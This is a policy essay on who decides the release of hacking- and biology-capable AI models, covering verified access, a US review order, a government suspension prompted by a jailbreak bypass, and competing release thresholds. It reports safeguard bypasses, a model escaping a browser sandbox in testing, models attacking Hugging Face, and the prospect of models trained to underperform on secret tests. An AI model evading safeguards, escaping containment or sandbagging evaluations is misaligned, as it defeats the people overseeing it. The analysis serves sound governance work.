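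Even perfect proof of identity doesn't show what someone intends to do. In one of OpenAI's examples from August, a user asks for a Mac program that gets past the system's password prompts and decrypts the cookies stored by Chrome. Someone with those cookies may be able to get into websites where the victim is logged in. The user doesn't say whose computer it is or why they want the program. They could be a professional testing a company's laptops, or a thief. GPT-5.6 Sol refused, with and without Blue, but GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. Almost the only safeguard in this case was the decision to admit the user to Red.

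Knowing a user's name makes punishment easier, which will deter many criminals. It is less likely to deter someone with a clean record who is careful or lives where the police won't act. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the form for organisations, acknowledges that the checks will not prevent all misuse.

Developers could check permission more directly for some targets. Companies that issue security certificates for websites often ask the applicant to place a particular file on the site, which only someone who controls it can do. An AI developer could require the same before its model attacked a web address. This would have stopped a user from aiming the React exploit at someone else's server, but it wouldn't work for the Mac program, which the user could copy to any computer.

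### Verified access in biology

Developers also restrict some models for the life sciences, such as GPT-Rosalind. Verified access is harder to design in this field than in cybersecurity, because a hospital can authorise an attack on its own network but nobody can authorise making a virus more contagious. The developer has to judge the purpose of the research and the laboratory's safety procedures, which it can't do by checking a passport.

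The case for admitting lone individuals is also weaker in biology. A volunteer maintainer can fix her software library from a laptop, but most biologists need a laboratory to test a model's suggestions, and that laboratory usually belongs to an institution the developer can check. Restricting access to institutions would still hurt small companies and researchers who work only with data, whose situation is most like the maintainer's. Fable 5 doesn't help them much either, because it passes molecular design to a weaker model.

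Mistakenly approving someone could also do much more harm with a biology model than with a hacking model. If a verified security tester turns out to be a criminal, the developer can close his account and his victims can repair their systems, though they can't undo the theft of any data. Closing an account would not stop a virus that had started to spread. A developer could therefore reasonably accept thousands of individual applicants for a hacking model and still require institutional supervision for a biology model, even if the two had similar rates of misuse.

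## Who should decide, the developer or the government?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all choose who gets their less restricted models. Until 2026, the US government let the companies make those choices and decide whether to release a model at all. In June it intervened twice. Anthropic withdrew two models from all its customers after an order from the Department of Commerce, and OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 from the public for two weeks at the government's request.

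### How the White House became involved

The Trump administration entered office promising not to interfere with the AI industry, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. It was in a dispute with Anthropic before Mythos appeared. Harris and Cho explain in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the company had asked the Department of Defense not to use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk.

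Mythos Preview gave the administration a reason to take more interest in releases. In the spring, the White House reportedly resisted giving the model to more organisations, while preparing to let federal departments use a version of it. In early May, the Department of Commerce announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the earlier policy of fast innovation without guardrails.

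Officials then argued for weeks about how much further to go. In May, Trump declined to sign an early draft of an executive order that would have given the government 90 days with a new model. His concerns included the length of the review, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*. On 2 June he signed a version that shortened the period to 30 days. A law firm's note on Mondaq describes the change as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. On the same day, Anthropic announced that Mythos would go to about 200 organisations instead of 50, so the earlier resistance had at most delayed the expansion.

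David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the White House, defended the shorter period. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) quotes him arguing that companies could fit 30 days of government testing around their other preparations without having to delay a release. He added that the lawyers meant calendar days, because "in the AI race, every day counts". He expected the process to cover only models with a large jump in hacking ability.

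### What the order contains

*Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register, asks several agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government can choose together.

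The 30 days therefore come before the partners get the model, not before the public does. A developer might give a model to the agencies on 1 March, to its partners on 31 March and to everyone else in June. The order does not limit how long the partners can have the model to themselves, so Sacks is right about delays only if that stage is short or would have happened anyway. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered the agencies only a week would still be taking part.

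The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems, decides which models are covered. He consults other officials and relies on a classified test of the models' hacking ability. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Because the test is only about cybersecurity, a model that was very good at designing biological viruses but poor at finding software flaws would not be covered.

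The order also doesn't say what happens if the agencies decide that a model is dangerous, and it gives them no power to refuse a release or require stronger safeguards. Section 3(c) says that nothing in that part of the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models. Just Security argues that the president could not have created such a requirement without an existing law that allowed it or a new one from Congress.

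However, section 3(c) only means that the order doesn't grant that power. It doesn't stop the government from blocking a model under another law, as it did ten days later.

The order also gave the Department of Homeland Security 30 days to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies to check newly found vulnerabilities and coordinate patches. If this works, the hospital with two technicians might get help without applying to a developer. But the order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners, and the note on Mondaq advises companies that want to be chosen to approach the agencies early, which is probably easier for a large bank with lawyers than for a small hospital.

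### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week after Trump signed the order, when the agencies had barely begun work on the framework. The next month went as follows:

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who could use the model afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Everyone for Fable 5, selected partners for Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce restricts access by foreign nationals | No customers |
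| 26 June | Commerce approves a partial return of Mythos 5 | A set of US organisations |
| 26 June | OpenAI starts a limited preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request | A small group of partners |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on Anthropic's models | Fable 5 returns to the public on 1 July |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 | Everyone |

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which turned out to be the Amazon researchers' bypass. The company had received only verbal evidence of the bypass and considered it minor. It complied but argued that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. No developer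 can yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, so Anthropic thought applying this standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases.

Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but that the process used in this case did not meet that standard.

Commerce gave its limited reasons in a private letter, so the government's side is harder to reconstruct, but there was a strong argument for acting. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from the most capable hacking model on sale, and three days after launch, officials heard that somebody had got past them. They couldn't know that evening whether the method would expose only a few simple flaws or soon unlock much more, and the company reassuring them was selling the model. Officials could later lift a pause,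 but they couldn't undo theft from a hospital or damage to a power station.

Secrecy also had a purpose. Publishing the details of a working bypass would have shown everyone with an account how to use it, and officials may have had information about foreign hackers that they couldn't share. These reasons justify keeping the details from the public, but they are much less convincing as grounds for withholding the evidence from Anthropic, which had to build the fix.

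Over the next two weeks, the company and the government worked on one together. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that they had made significant progress and that the company was committed to developing standards for security assessments. Four days later, he also confirmed the lifting of the controls, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

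The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped the restriction after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, have its staff work alongside government testers, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and supply computing power for research. It described some of this as a continuation of nearly two years of cooperation. Even so, it is hard to call the commitments voluntary, because Anthropic made them while the government was blocking its best product.

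The episode also showed that a review gives developers little protection. Anthropic had worked with the US government and others to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The testing didn't prevent the directive, because nobody had agreed what the company would be entitled to if the safeguards passed.

### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

Export controls are laws that let the government require a licence before someone sends sensitive goods or knowledge abroad. They also apply inside the United States. If an American engineer shows controlled technical plans to a foreign colleague in Ohio, the law can treat that as an export to the colleague's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export.

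Export controls are an awkward fit for a hosted model. When a user in Lyon asks Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on the developer's servers and only the answer crosses the border. The government could argue that some answers, such as a working exploit, are sensitive technology, or that using the model amounts to receiving its abilities. But most answers are recipes, essays and ordinary code. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls. Commerce lifted it after 18 days, which left little time for a court to decide whether the law covers access to a hosted model.

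According to The Edge Singapore, the letter required Anthropic to get US permission before giving foreign nationals anywhere, including its own employees, access to the models. The rule still allowed American customers to use both models, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

Ordinary account details don't help much in establishing a user's nationality. An internet address shows roughly where a computer is but not its owner's nationality, and foreigners who live in the United States can have American bank cards. Many people also use a model through another company's product. If the appointment-software company built Fable 5 into its program, Anthropic would know who the company was but not who the clinic's receptionist was.

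Even a nationality check that was right 99% of the time would have made too many mistakes. If 100 million people used a model and half of them were foreign nationals, the check would admit 500,000 people whom the rule excludes and turn away 500,000 Americans. Anthropic's only safe course was therefore to switch the models off.

This also explains why Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, came back first. It had a small number of known customers, so the government could approve a list of American organisations. Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. Such checks would make a future order less disruptive for Americans, but everyone would have to hand over identity documents, and foreign users would be easier to cut off.

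The directive seems to have hurt the government too. On 24 June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that some staff at the agency, whose director was supposed to be judging models like this one, could no longer use it.

### GPT-5.6

The government intervened before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, so nobody lost a model they were already using. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company showed officials its plans and the models' abilities before the launch. The officials asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners, and OpenAI told the government who was taking part.

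OpenAI agreed, but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, companies, defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the preview as the best way to reach a wider release within weeks, while working with the administration on a process that developers could reuse.

The government's request is easier to defend than the directive, since two more weeks of testing did the public little harm. But it is unclear what standard the government applied. OpenAI had found that its flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell below the Critical level for cybersecurity in its own rules. In tests on Chromium and Firefox, the model found flaws and the building blocks of exploits, but did not produce a complete exploit by itself. Either the officials used a lower threshold than OpenAI or they didn't trust OpenAI's measurement. OpenAI's acknowledgement that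 tests can't capture every way of using a model or combining it with other tools supports the second explanation.

The request to OpenAI also makes it less likely that the government was simply punishing Anthropic, which people had reason to suspect given the dispute over military use. OpenAI had no such dispute and still had to wait. However, it got a request before launch, while Anthropic got an order afterwards.

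The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day the preview began, treats the two cases as proof that the June order had created "a de facto involuntary licensing" system. In August, the left-leaning Center for American Progress reached much the same conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which calls the framework voluntary in name only. The label is slightly too strong for GPT-5.6, because nobody has shown what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. But when OpenAI made its choice, its managers surely knew that Commerce had taken a competitor's model off the market two weeks earlier.

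### A framework that few people have read

The 60 days ended at the beginning of August. The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete, but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Many people had expected to read the framework because the order classifies the test of hacking ability but not the framework itself. A White House official told Axios that the administration did not intend to "broadcast" everything that was unclassified.

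The next day, officials went through the framework with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would get the details. Outsiders could not tell which trusted partners would have early access, or whether these could include foreign governments.

There are good reasons to keep the test itself secret. If developers knew the exact tasks, they could train a model to do badly on them, and a published list of the skills that worry the NSA might help foreign agencies. These reasons don't apply to the rules on how to submit a model, how the government protects it, or how partners are chosen. A developer that doesn't know these rules can't plan for them and may find out late that it needs another month.

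Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right asked for the framework's publication in September, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Those developers have the most to lose from unclear rules. OpenAI can give a model to partners in June and to the public in July, but a developer that gives partners the weights has to trust every partner not to leak them.

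In late August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed unknowns including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

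On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA published advice on a different problem, incidents in which an AI system breaks its operator's rules during training or testing. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the ten voluntary practices include strict limits on network access and ways to stop a system quickly. They would have been useful before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, but they don't help a developer decide who should get a finished model.

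Six large companies also signed a voluntary accord with Trump on 29 September. He called it "morally binding" and rejected new federal rules, according to ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026). On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on dates. Each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and should aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord leaves the decision to release a model with the company, though an auditor might notice a badly tested release.

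The administration's main aim is still to give defenders a head start. In a joint statement on 2 December, three federal cybersecurity bodies confirmed that AI companies had found weaknesses in some current cryptography. They saw no immediate and widespread threat, but they expected criminals and hostile states to gain such abilities eventually and wanted important systems strengthened first, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. On this view, who controls a release matters mainly because it affects how much time defenders have to prepare.

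### Powers in Europe and the American states

The European Commission has a more explicit power. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and under Article 93 it can require a developer to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

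In Europe, too, a developer can release a model without a licence from the Commission. The Commission acts afterwards, as Commerce did with Fable 5, but it must follow a set procedure. It must give the developer its exact grounds and normally at least ten working days to respond. In an emergency, it can act first and hear the developer later. The developer can then challenge the decision in the EU's courts. If the Commission had received the report about Fable 5, it might have acted just as quickly, but it could not have sent a letter without giving reasons.

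The European rule is also easier to obey because it applies to a market rather than a nationality. A developer can stop offering a model in the EU by blocking accounts and connections there, although some users will get around the block. People outside the EU keep their access, so the rule does little to stop an attacker elsewhere from using the model to break into a European hospital's computers.

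American states have less direct control. California has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Neither law requires developers to ask permission before a release. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June for deceptive and unfair practices, and later asked a court for a temporary injunction to halt the development of ChatGPT, according to ASPI. A judge would have to hear OpenAI's side and explain the decision, which is an advantage over the letter of 12 June. But if a court in one state could stop a model that people use everywhere, a developer might have to satisfy fifty attorneys general with different ideas of what is safe.

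### Comparing the ways to decide

A government could leave release decisions to developers, offer a voluntary review, or pass a law requiring developers to get approval for their most dangerous models.

| | Developer decides | Voluntary review | Approval under a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Knows the model best, but has little secret intelligence | Combines both if each side shares what it knows | Depends on whom the agency can hire |
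| Speed | Can release or withdraw a model within a day | Up to 30 days before partners get it | Probably slower, unless the law sets a deadline |
| Conflict of interest | Earns money from the release | Agencies want to use the models they judge | The same, and companies will lobby over the rules |
| Accountability | To customers and investors, and to courts after harm | Unclear, because each side can point to the other | To the legislature and the courts |
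| Appeal | None for people the developer turns away | None in the June order | The law can create one |

Rajeev Gupta, a co-founder of the insurance company Cowbell, told Infosecurity Magazine that the government "simply isn't equipped" to oversee these models by itself. The Fable 5 case partly supports him. Amazon's researchers found the bypass after both Anthropic and the government had tested the safeguards, which shows that the developer's own experts miss things too. Gupta suggested a public-private body, paid for by the AI companies and backed by legal powers. Such a body could hire better people than most agencies can, but it would depend on money from the companies it judged.

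The developer's conflict of interest is obvious, but the NSA has one too. It breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones, and unrepaired flaws can help it break in. It might therefore prefer that a very good flaw-finding model stay with a few American organisations, even where wider access would get more flaws fixed. There is no evidence that the NSA has decided anything on this basis, but outsiders couldn't tell if it had, because the test is classified and the framework is unpublished.

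Speed matters most after a release, when someone reports a dangerous jailbreak. Withdrawing the model makes sense if

*chance that the danger is real > (daily cost of withdrawal × days) ÷ harm prevented*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing a popular model costs its users $20 million a day and that a serious bypass would cause $5 billion of damage. An 18-day withdrawal would cost $360 million, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that the bypass is serious is above 7.2%. If experts could settle the question in three days, the withdrawal would cost $60 million and a chance above 1.2% would be enough. A government that can check a report quickly is therefore justified in acting on weaker evidence. The directive of 12 June could be reasonable on the first evening but unreasonable by the end of the second week, if tests had by then shown that older models could do the same work.

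The existing arrangements are weakest in how they let companies appeal government decisions. Under Section 5(c), the June order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A company can still sue over action the government takes under another law, as Anthropic did after its dispute with the Department of Defense. One court permanently struck down an important designation on constitutional and procedural grounds, but an appeals court let another stand. Harris and Cho consider the results mixed. Courts can evidently restrain the government, but lawsuits are usually too slow to help with an 18-day ban.

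Others have even less recourse than the developer. A foreign bank that lost Mythos 5 on 12 June had no decision addressed to it that it could appeal, and neither does a security firm that the government and a developer leave off their list of partners. Diana Kelley of the security company Noma told Infosecurity Magazine that voluntary programmes work "only when they create real accountability". She gave the example of software flaw reporting, which improved once companies had published where to send a report, how long an answer would take and what legal protection the finder had. The White House could publish similar information for the framework without revealing any of the classified test.

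Requiring approval for every powerful model would solve some of these problems but create others. An agency that gets the blame for a disaster but no credit for a useful release will tend to be slow to approve models. Congress could exempt the agency from some of the usual procedures so that it could keep up with new models, but outsiders rely on those procedures to learn about a rule and object to it. Open weights raise a further difficulty, because American courts have not settled how far constitutional free speech protection covers publishing a model.

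*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the June order rejects mandatory approval but lays the groundwork for it by creating a government test for when a model has become dangerous. That may be too optimistic while outsiders cannot examine the test. A more limited law could leave most release decisions to developers and use the test to let an agency pause for a few days any model above the threshold. The agency would have to give the developer written reasons and evidence, and ask a judge if it needed more time. Such a law would have let the government act on 12 June, but would also have required it to show Anthropic the report, which Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

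Neither kind of American law would control a model whose weights a foreign developer has already published. The Commerce Department could order Anthropic to switch off Fable 5, but there was nobody it could order to switch off the copies of Kimi K2.7 on other people's machines. Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, according to Anthropic's tests.

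## How could the threshold for a public release be set?

A law that let an agency pause any model above a threshold would need a good threshold. The test behind the June order's threshold is classified, but AI companies have published their own thresholds, and OpenAI has already had to apply its highest one.

### The companies' thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's rules for models that could contribute to severe harm, defined as death or serious injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI sets two levels in each field it tracks. A model is High if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and Critical if it may create an unprecedented one.

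| Field and level | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, High | Automate complete attacks on reasonably protected targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Safeguards against misuse before outside release |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | Build working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets from a general goal | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified strong enough safeguards, which must cover development as well as release |
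| Biology and chemistry, High | Help someone with basic technical training make a known threat, beyond what tools available in 2021 could do | Safeguards against misuse before outside release |
| Biology and chemistry, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat without human help when connected to laboratory equipment | The same halt as for cybersecurity |

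Neither level rules out a public release. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical for cybersecurity, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. Experts had watched the model break out of a protected browser and run commands on the underlying computer. It had also combined several flaws in a protected operating system to gain full control from an ordinary account. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company started releasing Astra broadly on 3 September because it believed the safeguards had reduced the risk enough.

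Outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI kept to its own rule about halting development. It stopped some training for two weeks and held back a larger run until 28 August, but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in August the company had also begun rewriting the framework that sets these rules. In September, OpenAI described what Astra's safeguards had to prevent, but gave no maximum failure rate.

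CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber is also rated Critical, up from High for GPT-5.6-Cyber, and that OpenAI gave it only to selected customers. Two models with the same rating had very different releases because the rating describes what a model can do with its protections off, while the release depends on how well OpenAI thinks the protections work.

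Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that can help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and CB-2 covers models that can help capable groups make new ones that could do far more damage. Anthropic treats such ability as a reason for safeguards more than as a bar to release, so it could sell Fable 5 to the public with nearly all biology questions blocked. Its written policy did not require it to restrict Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, so Anthropic made the decision that started this debate outside its own thresholds, as a matter of judgement.

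Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The September 2025 version of its rules includes a level for models that help substantially with high-impact cyberattacks. An internal governance body must approve a written argument that the release is safe enough before a model that has reached a level can become generally available.

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, each developer that signs defines its own measurable risk tiers and may release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to meet the code. The framework has three tiers for hacking. The middle one closely follows the High level, and the top one repeats the Critical level almost word for word.

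But the two OpenAI documents define serious harm very differently. The risks in the newer one include contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Suppose a gang used a model to shut down hospitals across a country, causing 60 deaths and $2 billion of damage. That would count as serious harm under the newer document but fall far short under the older one. Yet OpenAI measures its models against nearly the same levels of ability in both, so its choice of harm figure evidently had little effect on where it set those levels.

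The weakest part of OpenAI's rules is the standard for safeguards, which must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the High standard "super vague" and says it is unclear how much assurance would be enough. This vagueness has already caused a dispute. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, notes an allegation that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as High for cybersecurity, without certain safeguards that some people thought the rating required.

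### Absolute capability

A developer could avoid arguing about safeguards by looking only at what the model can do:

*release to the public only if the model's ability < the threshold*

This rule is useful because the developer can test the model before anyone outside has it, and doesn't need to guess how many criminals will try to misuse it. A sales department would also find a failed test harder to dispute than an estimate.

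The word "many" in OpenAI's Critical level still leaves room for judgement. The detailed examples that OpenAI gave for Astra involved a browser, an operating system and V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. Those are important targets, and OpenAI made the cautious decision that they were enough to represent many critical systems. A company that wanted to avoid the rating could have asked for more examples.

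The main failure of an absolute threshold is that it stays the same when circumstances change. If Lambert is right about the open-weight GLM-5.3, attackers can already get Mythos Preview's abilities from it. An absolute threshold would still keep Mythos Preview from the public, including a hospital technician who can't run GLM-5.3 herself.

### Marginal risk

A developer can allow for other tools by counting only the harm that its own release would add:

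*added harm = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it*

A developer could release a model if the harm it would add to what is already possible is below some limit. Added harm is the right measure for a single decision, because nobody benefits when a developer withholds something that attackers already have. It causes problems when several developers make the same calculation one after another.

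Suppose each developer may release a model that raises the expected harm from cyberattacks by up to 10%. Eight developers release models in turn, and each adds exactly 10% to the total that it finds. Every release passes, but together they more than double the harm:

*1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14*

None of the eight developers did anything that looked dangerous by itself, but each release became part of the baseline the next developer used to assess its own model.

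A fixed baseline prevents this. If every developer had to compare total harm with its level before the first release, the second model would fail, because the total would be 21% above the baseline. OpenAI does something similar in biology, where it compares models with the tools available in 2021. But a fixed baseline eventually becomes an absolute threshold. By 2030, an ordinary model might fail a comparison with 2021, even though withholding it would protect nobody.

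OpenAI tries to deal with both problems in a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if it

- has rigorously confirmed what the competitor did,
- judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk,
- tells the public about the change, and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

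The last condition stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but if the competitor keeps weakening its safeguards, OpenAI could weaken its own each time and still meet the condition. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent that, and it needs a fixed starting point for the same reason the eight releases did. The public announcement may be more useful in practice, since outsiders could count how often OpenAI had used the clause.

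### The risk that remains after safeguards

Fable 5 and Astra reached the public because their developers thought that safeguards would stop most misuse. The rule for such a release is:

*remaining risk = chance of a successful bypass × harm that follows*

Suppose 1,000 people a year seriously try to misuse a public model, each has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, and each success causes $10 million of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year. A developer could compare this with the model's benefits, or a government could set a limit on expected harm for every developer.

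OpenAI's test results supply a small part of this calculation. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of jailbreak tests, so 8.5% got past the model's own training. If a classifier then stopped 90% of those, 0.85% of the original requests would get through. But this assumes that the two layers fail independently. A disguised request that gets past the model may get past the classifier for the same reason, and then the second layer adds much less protection.

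A long run of failed attacks is weaker evidence than it looks. None of the 2,000 submissions in Anthropic's private competition broke Fable 5's safeguards. If the true success rate were 0.15% per attempt, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no success in 2,000 independent attempts:

*(1 − 0.0015)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05*

At that rate, about 1,500 of a million attempts by real attackers would succeed. The contestants may also have been more or less skilled than future attackers.

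The rule's main flaw is that it treats bypasses as independent. In the example with 1,000 attackers, a 1% chance each means about ten successes in a typical year. Suppose instead that each year there is a 1% chance that somebody posts a working jailbreak online and all 1,000 attackers use it. The average is still ten successes a year, but in 99 years out of 100 nothing happens, and in the other year the harm is $10 billion. A developer that looked only at the average would consider both situations equally risky. It should also ask how bad the worst plausible year would be and how quickly it could block a published method, which depends on whether it hosts the model.

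### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Energy and aviation companies have long had to make one before putting a system into service. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants safety cases to be a core part of the rules for models at the level of Mythos, partly because developers would have to write down their assumptions and what they are still unsure about.

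A developer might start with the claim that a public release won't let an unskilled criminal take over a hospital's network. It then has to explain why. OpenAI lists three kinds of supporting claim about malicious users:

- **Robustness:** the user can't get the dangerous help, because the model refuses and its refusals withstand jailbreaks.
- **Usage monitoring:** if the user does get some help, people and automated systems will notice and stop him before the harm becomes unacceptable.
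- **Trust-based access:** the people who have the model won't use it to cause severe harm.

The developer of a public model can't use the third claim, so it needs more evidence for the other two. Anthropic relied mostly on the third claim for Mythos Preview, whose classifiers blocked nothing. The developer of the public model would then give evidence for each claim. To support the claim about monitoring, it could have a testing company attack a copy of a hospital's network and measure how many steps of the attack the testers finish before the monitoring system cuts them off.

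A good safety case also includes the conditions that would invalidate it. In its document for the EU and California, OpenAI promises to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. For Fable 5, one condition might have been a bypass that worked for several consecutive steps of an attack. If Anthropic and the government had agreed on such a condition before the launch, they could have checked Amazon's report against it on 12 June.

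The method's main weakness is that the company that wants to sell the model usually writes the argument. The company can present a thousand hours of failed jailbreaks as strong evidence and leave out that the testers attacked a different model. It can also miss a danger in good faith, and a careful argument about browsers doesn't help if the model turns out to be unusually good at attacking infusion pumps. An independent reviewer can catch misleading evidence more easily than an overlooked danger. Americans for Responsible Innovation adds that safety cases don't address abilities that spread without the developer, for example through published research.

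A safety case is also an incomplete rule, because reviewers still need to know how much risk is acceptable. They could take that limit from one of the other three rules.

### The four rules applied to four releases

The table applies each rule to a full public release of four models. The open-weight model is hypothetical and has the same abilities as Astra. The verdicts are the author's judgements, not the companies'.

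| Rule | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Fable 5, June 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Open-weight model equal to Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute capability, using OpenAI's Critical level | Borderline: it took over FreeBSD servers remotely but failed against Linux | Probably restrict, since the model underneath was stronger | Restrict | Restrict |
| Marginal risk | Restrict: public tools were months behind at building exploits | Release if the safeguards hold, since most of what it then offers attackers is available elsewhere | Release on the same condition | Restrict the first such model; release later ones if equal weights are already public |
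| Remaining risk | Restrict: its classifiers blocked nothing | Close call: a skilled team got past the safeguards for single questions within hours | Close call, leaning towards release | Restrict: users can remove the safeguards |
| Safety case | Good enough for known partners, not for the public | Plausible, if the developer can repair bypasses quickly | Plausible, if outsiders confirm the company's tests | Very hard to make, because nobody can monitor use or withdraw the model |

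The rules mostly lead to the same decision for Mythos Preview, so Anthropic's decision in April doesn't depend on which rule is used. Their results differ most for Astra. Someone who judges a model by its ability alone would have kept it from the public, while someone who trusts the safeguards would have released it. The disagreement about Astra is therefore mostly about how much OpenAI's safeguard tests can prove.

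The entries in the open-weight column depend on timing. The first developer to publish weights at Astra's level would give attackers a new capability and could not withdraw it, while the fifth might add almost nothing. A marginal rule therefore gives careful developers an incentive to wait for a careless one to publish first.

### Can anyone measure the ability?

All four rules require measuring what the model can do, and the tests quickly become outdated. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that OpenAI's models improved from 27% to 76% on a set of hacking contests between August and November 2025. A test on which scores rise that fast is useful for about one generation of models.

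Astra then scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test that Anthropic had used for Fable 5's classifiers. A perfect score doesn't show how much harder a task the model could manage. It may also overstate the model's ability, because the flaws were public and the model might have seen them in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8 that had become public more recently. On this version, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far less text. During the test, it also found and used two zero-days that weren't part of it.

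ETV Bharat reports that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, a harder test, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. So a model can be Critical and still fail more than half of a hacking test. No single score marks the point where a model becomes Critical, which makes the threshold difficult to write into law.

A test's target matters as much as the model's score. OpenAI's Critical level is about well-protected systems, so taking over AISI's undefended company network doesn't show that a model is Critical. Failure is more informative, because a model that can't take over an undefended network is unlikely to manage a defended one. OpenAI likewise says that some of its automatic tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that they can't prove it has.

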